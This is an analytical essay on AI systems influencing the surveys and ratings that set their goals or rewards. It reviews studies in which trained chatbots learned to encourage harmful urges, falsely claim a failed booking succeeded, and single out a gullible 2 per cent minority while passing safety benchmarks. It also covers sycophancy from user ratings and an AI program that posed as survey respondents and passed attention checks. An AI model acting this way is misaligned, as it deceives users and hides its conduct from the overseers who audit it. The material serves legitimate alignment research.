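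Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect real preferences, particularly when one answer is plainly better than another. They expect this to be less true for unfamiliar or contested questions about values, the kind a value specification is most likely to include. Inattention explains only part of the inconsistency, since raters who passed attention checks also gave inconsistent answers.

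The evidence therefore fits a population in which some people have firm views and others don't. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 35 always choose A, 40 always choose B and 25 choose whichever the wording favours. A questionnaire that favours A produces a 60–40 majority for A, and one that favours B produces a 65–35 majority for B. An AI whose goal depends on the result can score 10 instead of 6 by choosing the first questionnaire, even though three quarters of the respondents have settled views.

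Treating the answers as evidence does not resolve this. The AI could give each questionnaire to a random half of the population and estimate how many people the wording affects. It would then know that B leads by 40 to 35 among people with firm views, but someone would still have to decide whether the other 25 count. Even before the survey, it is true that those 25 would choose A on one questionnaire and B on the other. But that fact doesn't determine which goal the AI should have, just as "A if there has been a campaign, and B if there has not" doesn't.

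Designers could make the target definite by averaging over a fixed set of wordings. If the set has one questionnaire that favours A and one that favours B, B wins by 52.5 to 47.5. If it has three that favour A for every one that favours B, A wins by 53.75 to 46.25. This target exists before the AI starts and the AI cannot change it, but the designers decide the result when they choose the set.

A larger sample doesn't help if the AI uses the wrong model of how people answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability of a choice *c* as

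P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is how much the person expects to value that choice and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. On this model, mistakes are random and the better option still wins in a large enough sample. An AI that used it with the first questionnaire would become more and more certain that people prefer A, when the wording had produced the majority.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences come from people's reasons and values, so an AI might find something more stable by asking why people chose as they did. A respondent who wavers over the foreign journalists may consistently value both press freedom and national security. But knowing that doesn't determine how they would trade one off against the other, which is what the survey was supposed to settle.

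The other responses also have trouble with these 25 people. Under a counterfactual design, whoever wrote the default questionnaire has effectively chosen the target. An indifferent AI has no incentive to prefer either wording but still has to use one, and might pick the shorter. The deliberators in a closed specification can spot the problem only if the archive contains results from both questionnaires. Limits on how far an AI may move people's views need a baseline, and any questionnaire used to measure that baseline has to be worded in some way.

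### Before or after deliberation

If many people have not thought about a question, designers could give them time to do so before recording their answers. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups and answers the questionnaire again. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the wider public would think if it had the same information and opportunity to talk.

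Answers given before the discussion are free of the organisers' influence, but some come from people who had no view until they saw the question. Later answers are better informed, but they may depend on who wrote the briefing, who led the groups and who else was in the room. An AI whose goal depended on the result could influence people by writing the briefing, just as it could with a persuasion campaign.

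If the 25 undecided respondents settle on B and stay there, the discussion has given them a view they didn't have before, and there is little reason to prefer their earlier answers. If the discussion also leads ten of the people who had always chosen B to change their answer, the designers have to choose between two views that those people sincerely held at different times. They would use the later view if the target is based on what people would want after reflection, and the earlier view if the target is fixed on the day before the AI starts.

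Repeating the event with different organisers would show how much the result depends on them. If groups with separately written briefings reach similar conclusions, an AI has some reason to treat those conclusions as views that reflection reveals. If the groups reach very different conclusions, the discussions are partly producing the views. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the briefings left out the same thing.

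### Anthropic's public constitution

The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to produce a list from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot through Polis, an online platform, and could add rules of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.

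The researchers chose among these with a score called group-aware consensus. Polis divided the participants into two groups by their pattern of votes, and the score of a statement *s* was

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s),

the probability that a random member of the first group agrees with the statement, multiplied by the same probability for the second. A statement that 85 per cent of each group accepted would score 0.7225, just below the cut-off of 0.723. One with 99 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other would score only 0.594. A large group therefore cannot push through a rule that a smaller one strongly rejects.

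The constitution Anthropic (2023) published from this process has 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlap with the company's own constitution, but it puts more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed about equally on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

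However, the public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often, in line with the public's rules about impartiality. People may want an AI to behave in ways that don't reflect their own opinions, so asking for their opinions and asking what rules it should follow can lead to different targets.

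The researchers made many decisions themselves. They set the cut-off so that the public list contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also wrote 21 example statements to start the voting, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's constitution. In pilots without examples, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples affected the final list much, because later voters saw many other statements. A second run with different examples would test this.

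The sample excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier pilot that included them had produced poor data. This is awkward for counterfactual designs whose default is a world without AI, since people in that world would know even less about what they were voting on. The finished constitution is more like a closed specification, because the model trained on it could not change the votes. It would also keep whatever effects the examples and wording had.

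Anthropic acknowledged that developers play an "outsized role" in selecting a model's values, and gave this as a reason for the exercise. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different objection, that principles chosen by most participants would also govern the model for users who disagreed with those principles. The group-aware score only partly addresses this, because it protects large blocs of opinion but not individuals.

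### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Spec.

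OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that another model might interpret the Spec differently, which could change the level of agreement. The agreement also doesn't show that people's views are stable, because people who form their answers on the spot can still agree if they respond to the same cues in the same way.

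The company used two methods to turn the rankings into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people wanted the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then decided what to adopt.

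According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted to allow content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults. The later October edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is consistent with this account. It permits a persuasive speech for a general audience but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities, and it still bars most erotica.

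The October edition also includes an example in which a model criticises "conversion therapy" as unscientific and harmful. The section on hateful content in OpenAI's April 2025 edition has no such example. The survey may have prompted the addition, since criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas of disagreement, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

OpenAI's refusals had a reasonable basis, because participants judged each example separately. Someone who ranked a tailored political message highly may not have considered what would happen if a model wrote millions of them. Their ranking may reflect a settled view about one message and still be weak evidence of what the general rule should be. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation and says it did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

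Treating the rankings as evidence about a good rule, rather than as the rule itself, allows for such considerations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for a target of this kind. They would align an AI with standards for its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and the people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards. Internal review can also stop a manipulated answer from becoming a rule, but it can stop an honest one too. At OpenAI, the reviewers were not the people who had answered the survey.

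### Public input in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Staff from across the company still approve the final changes. OpenAI updated the Spec again in August. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe clearer principles for teenagers' relationships with AI and for handling false premises, but do not mention a new survey.

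In January, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists Anthropic staff, external reviewers and several Claude models as contributors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, objects that the document leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that such a thorough text can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

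Researchers at Meta have built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with preferences from 15,000 people in five countries, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). It provides data for training models rather than amending a published list of values. A larger sample makes the averages more precise, but it doesn't show whether each person would give the same answer to a reworded question.

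### A study that could separate the two

PRISM contains repeated ratings of identical exchanges, and PluriHarms contains ratings of reworded requests. Researchers would need both kinds of comparison from the same people to distinguish views people already held from views produced by the question. They could ask each person about a rule for an AI in two wordings, then ask both questions again several weeks later, randomising the order and offering a "don't know" option each time.

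| Same wording, weeks apart | Different wording | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer | Same answer | A settled view |
| Same answer | Different answer | A view that depends on the wording |
| Different answer | Different answer | No stable view, or inattention |

Some people will change their minds between the two sessions, so the researchers should ask a separate group again after only a day. They would also need to ask people how they interpreted the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency, even if the researchers meant something else.

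The researchers could also test whether the answers predict what people do when a choice has consequences for them. For OpenAI's disputed rule, they could let participants choose whether their own chatbot may send them political messages tailored to their personal details. They could then compare that choice with how the same people had ranked tailored messages and voted on the general rule. If all three matched, and stayed the same when the wording changed, an AI would have good reason to treat the answers as evidence of a view people already held.

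## Do trained systems change the answers that determine their rewards?

In the survey example, an AI that perfectly compares its expected scores runs the persuasion campaign. A trained system might never make this comparison, but it could still come to influence its feedback in one of two ways.

A trained system could come to change the answers that determine its rewards through selection or planning. Selection can happen in reinforcement learning, where developers have a model produce many responses and adjust it so that highly rated ones become more likely. If some responses earn high ratings by misleading the rater, those become more likely too, even if the model has no representation of the rater. In planning, a model uses information about how its goal or reward will be determined to work out which answer would suit it, then acts to get that answer.

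The difference matters because a survey that fixes an AI's goal may happen only once. Selection requires many rounds in which influence is rewarded, so it would produce an AI that manipulates that survey only if earlier training had rewarded something similar. A planning AI could manipulate the survey at the first opportunity. Two examples of selection are the gridworld agents that learned which parent to ask and the model in the MONA experiments that learned to write easy tests for its own code.

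Some earlier evidence comes from simulated recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed those tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The researchers took the rule for how tastes change from earlier work, so the simulation shows that training can exploit such a rule if people follow it. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

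### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test with language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who gave it the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini played them in the fourth.

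| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Supporting the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
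| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot raised its ratings by learning to give users what they already wanted. In the booking setting, it hid a fact that would have lowered its rating. The smoking example is the closest of the four to the persuasion campaign, because it is the only one in which the chatbot changed what users did and thereby changed their later ratings. The researchers call that setting unrealistic because they arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience.

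The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. It arose through random variation in the chatbot's responses, and training selected for it. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. However, the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became too unstable to increase the harm further, so the experiment provides little evidence about long campaigns.

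### When only a few users are susceptible

At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means. The researchers thought this least plausible in the therapy setting, so they repeated that part with a population in which most users rewarded sound advice and as few as 2 per cent rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges. The background descriptions of this minority implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

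Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to encouragement. Encouragement earns 1 point from them and −1 from anyone else, and sound advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points, while treating the two groups differently averages 1. The gain is only 0.04 points, but training can still teach a system to treat the groups differently. In the survey of 100 people in which 35 always choose A, 40 always choose B and 25 follow the wording, an AI that could identify the 25 would need to steer only 16 of them to A for a majority. An auditor who checked how the AI treated a typical respondent would probably find nothing wrong.

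The researchers tried two main remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Even without this remedy, the version trained on users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored the same as the original model on those tests.

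The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried giving the filter a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained.

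To look for evidence of planning, the researchers asked a chatbot from the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often included a plan to manipulate or deceive the user for their own benefit. In a few traces, the reasoning included openly harmful motives. But the chatbot had not written out reasoning during training, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. The traces are consistent with planning, but also with a habit that training produced and the model then rationalised.

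The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them rate harmful replies highly. The experiment therefore tests what training does when a rater can be exploited. It doesn't measure how many people rate that way, though Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough for training to produce harmful replies. They also cite a study by Wen and others (2024) in which training on ratings from paid annotators led models to mislead people about whether factual and coding answers were correct.

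### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Ratings from real users contributed to this sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

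The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people gave in ChatGPT. OpenAI says such ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

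Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it tested the update. The small number of people who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Designers could make the same mistake if they checked a manipulated survey result by asking the respondents whether they were happy with it.

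The episode shows that approval can distort a model's behaviour in a real product, but the model didn't have to change what anyone wanted. If users already preferred agreeable answers, training only had to move the model towards giving them. The ratings supplied part of a reward whose rule was already fixed, roughly to get more approval, so they were not a value specification. A model trained this way is more like the AI that maximises satisfied wants than the AI whose goal depends on a survey result.

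OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This change should discourage flattery that people soon regret. But the model of changing reward functions shows that a longer planning horizon can also make it worthwhile to change people so that they are easier to satisfy.

Ratings of Anthropic's model Claude suggest that the problem extends beyond one company. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations classified as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The paper warns that training on such ratings could create bad incentives, but it did not study a model trained on them.

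### Experiments since October 2025

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini acted as 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. El and Zou trained the models on the majority's choices, then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

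In nine out of ten cases, harmful content became more common, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest reported rise was 188.6 per cent, when the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation went from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In Llama's posts, the same training reduced disinformation from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

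The researchers also showed real people pairs of product descriptions from Llama, one written before training and one after. People preferred the later description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), so what the model learned from simulated buyers carried over to real ones. But misrepresentation in those descriptions rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, far too little for false claims to explain most of the gain.

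Meta's results with real users are harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that Meta developed to increase engagement. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4 per cent on a measure of its depth. These models changed users' behaviour, as Meta intended, but engagement figures can't show whether people use a chatbot more because it has become better company or because it has made them want more of it.

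Meta took most of its reward from trained annotators because it found signals from users noisy. It built models to predict five kinds of user behaviour, including emoji reactions and whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes. It used only the predictions of continued conversation and of a thumbs up, and only to choose training examples. Nie and colleagues call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

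### How well can an AI persuade?

An AI that tried to change a survey result would also need the ability to do it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI's ability to persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

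| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Designers could therefore weaken an AI's influence on respondents by limiting how much it may write to them, though it would still persuade about as well as an expert.

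Respondents are unlikely to protect the survey by spotting false claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought their partner had lied. It is less clear how much an AI gains by tailoring its message to each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive and another that found only a small effect.

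The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. On average, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had discussed something else, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of this influence had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

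A survey that fixes an AI's goal would capture the effect before it faded. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Suppose 45 people prefer A and 55 prefer B. A would gain a majority if six people switched, so at the 48 per cent rate the AI would need to talk with about 13 of B's supporters just before the survey. The AI's goal would stay fixed even if most of those who switched returned to B within the year.

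Those figures come from paid volunteers, who may be easier to engage than the general public. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade people, so the experiments show how well it can persuade, not whether it would choose to.

### Inventing the respondents

An AI that could answer the survey itself might not need to persuade anyone. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete online surveys while posing as invented people. The program gives each invented person an age, income, education and home state, remembers earlier answers, and imitates human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

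A single added instruction could control its answers. Without one, it named China as America's main military rival in 86.3 per cent of trials. When Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China, the figure fell to 11.7 per cent. An instruction to favour one political party changed its answers about candidates and the president, but not the party it claimed to belong to, so the fake respondents would be hard to detect.

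Westwood then calculated how many such respondents it would have taken to change the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake ones would have reversed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader outside the margin of error. These numbers are small because the race was close, and reversing a poll takes only slightly more fake responses than the number of respondents separating the candidates. In a poll of the same size with a 55–45 split, it would take about 160.

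Westwood did not insert fake answers into a real poll, and an attacker would need accounts that the polling company accepts and selects. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents among respondents on seven platforms. Their five tests caught every commercial AI agent working from simple instructions, but flagged only 2.4 per cent of people who took the survey in person. The share of online respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on MTurk. Some of those who failed were probably people who had looked up or pasted in their answers.

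Other researchers think the danger is overstated. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's work conflates distinct risks, though one of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that found likely AI-written text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16 per cent of responses from a thirteenth.

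Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never detected it, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money. An AI whose goal depended on the survey's result would have a different reason to pay. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses needed to reverse the result of Westwood's poll with the widest margin would cost about $324. Identity checks at enrolment would therefore protect such a survey better than making fraud unprofitable.

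As in the persuasion experiments, the program distorted the polls because somebody told it to. Westwood also found that, without such instructions, the program could often guess a researcher's hypothesis and could then give answers that supported it. This could bias a survey even if the AI had nothing to gain from the result.

### Testing an AI whose goal depends on a survey

Outside the gridworld, none of these experiments gave an AI a goal that depended on answers it could affect. Researchers could do so with volunteers and a harmless question. For example, groups of nine people could talk with an AI and then vote on whether it should write a guide to their town as a list of facts (A) or as a set of stories (B). The AI would know the rules in advance. Its instructions would tell it to explain both formats and then to score as highly as possible on the one that wins, without mentioning persuasion.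 The researchers would assign each group at random to one of four versions:

| Version | What the vote does | Points available for A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sets the AI's goal | 10 and 6 |
| 2 | Sets the AI's goal | 6 and 10 |
| 3 | Sets the AI's goal | 8 and 8 |
| 4 | Gives evidence about a goal already fixed by an earlier secret vote | 10 and 6 |

If A won more often in the first version than in the second, the AI would be steering people towards whichever goal was easier for it. The third version would measure how much its explanations favour one format by accident. In the fourth, the AI has nothing to gain from changing people's votes, so any steering would suggest that it had misunderstood the rules or was acting from habit. About 170 groups per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in A's wins from 50 to 65 per cent. That would take 6,120 volunteers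 in total, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

To distinguish planning from selection, the researchers could first test a model not trained on this task. Steering at that stage would be evidence of planning, although it could also be a habit from earlier training. They could then train the model for many rounds on the first version only, and switch it to the second without further training. The model would keep promoting A if it had only learned to do that, but would start promoting B if it worked out which result would benefit it.

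The AI should also be able to word the question, decide whom to invite, and cancel the vote. Reviewers could judge whether its explanations were even-handed without knowing which version of the AI wrote them.

If the AI left the vote alone, the result would be harder to interpret. The AI might have recognised the set-up as a test, or the four-point difference between the two scores might have been too small to affect its behaviour. The researchers could try larger differences to see whether the AI ever steered the vote.
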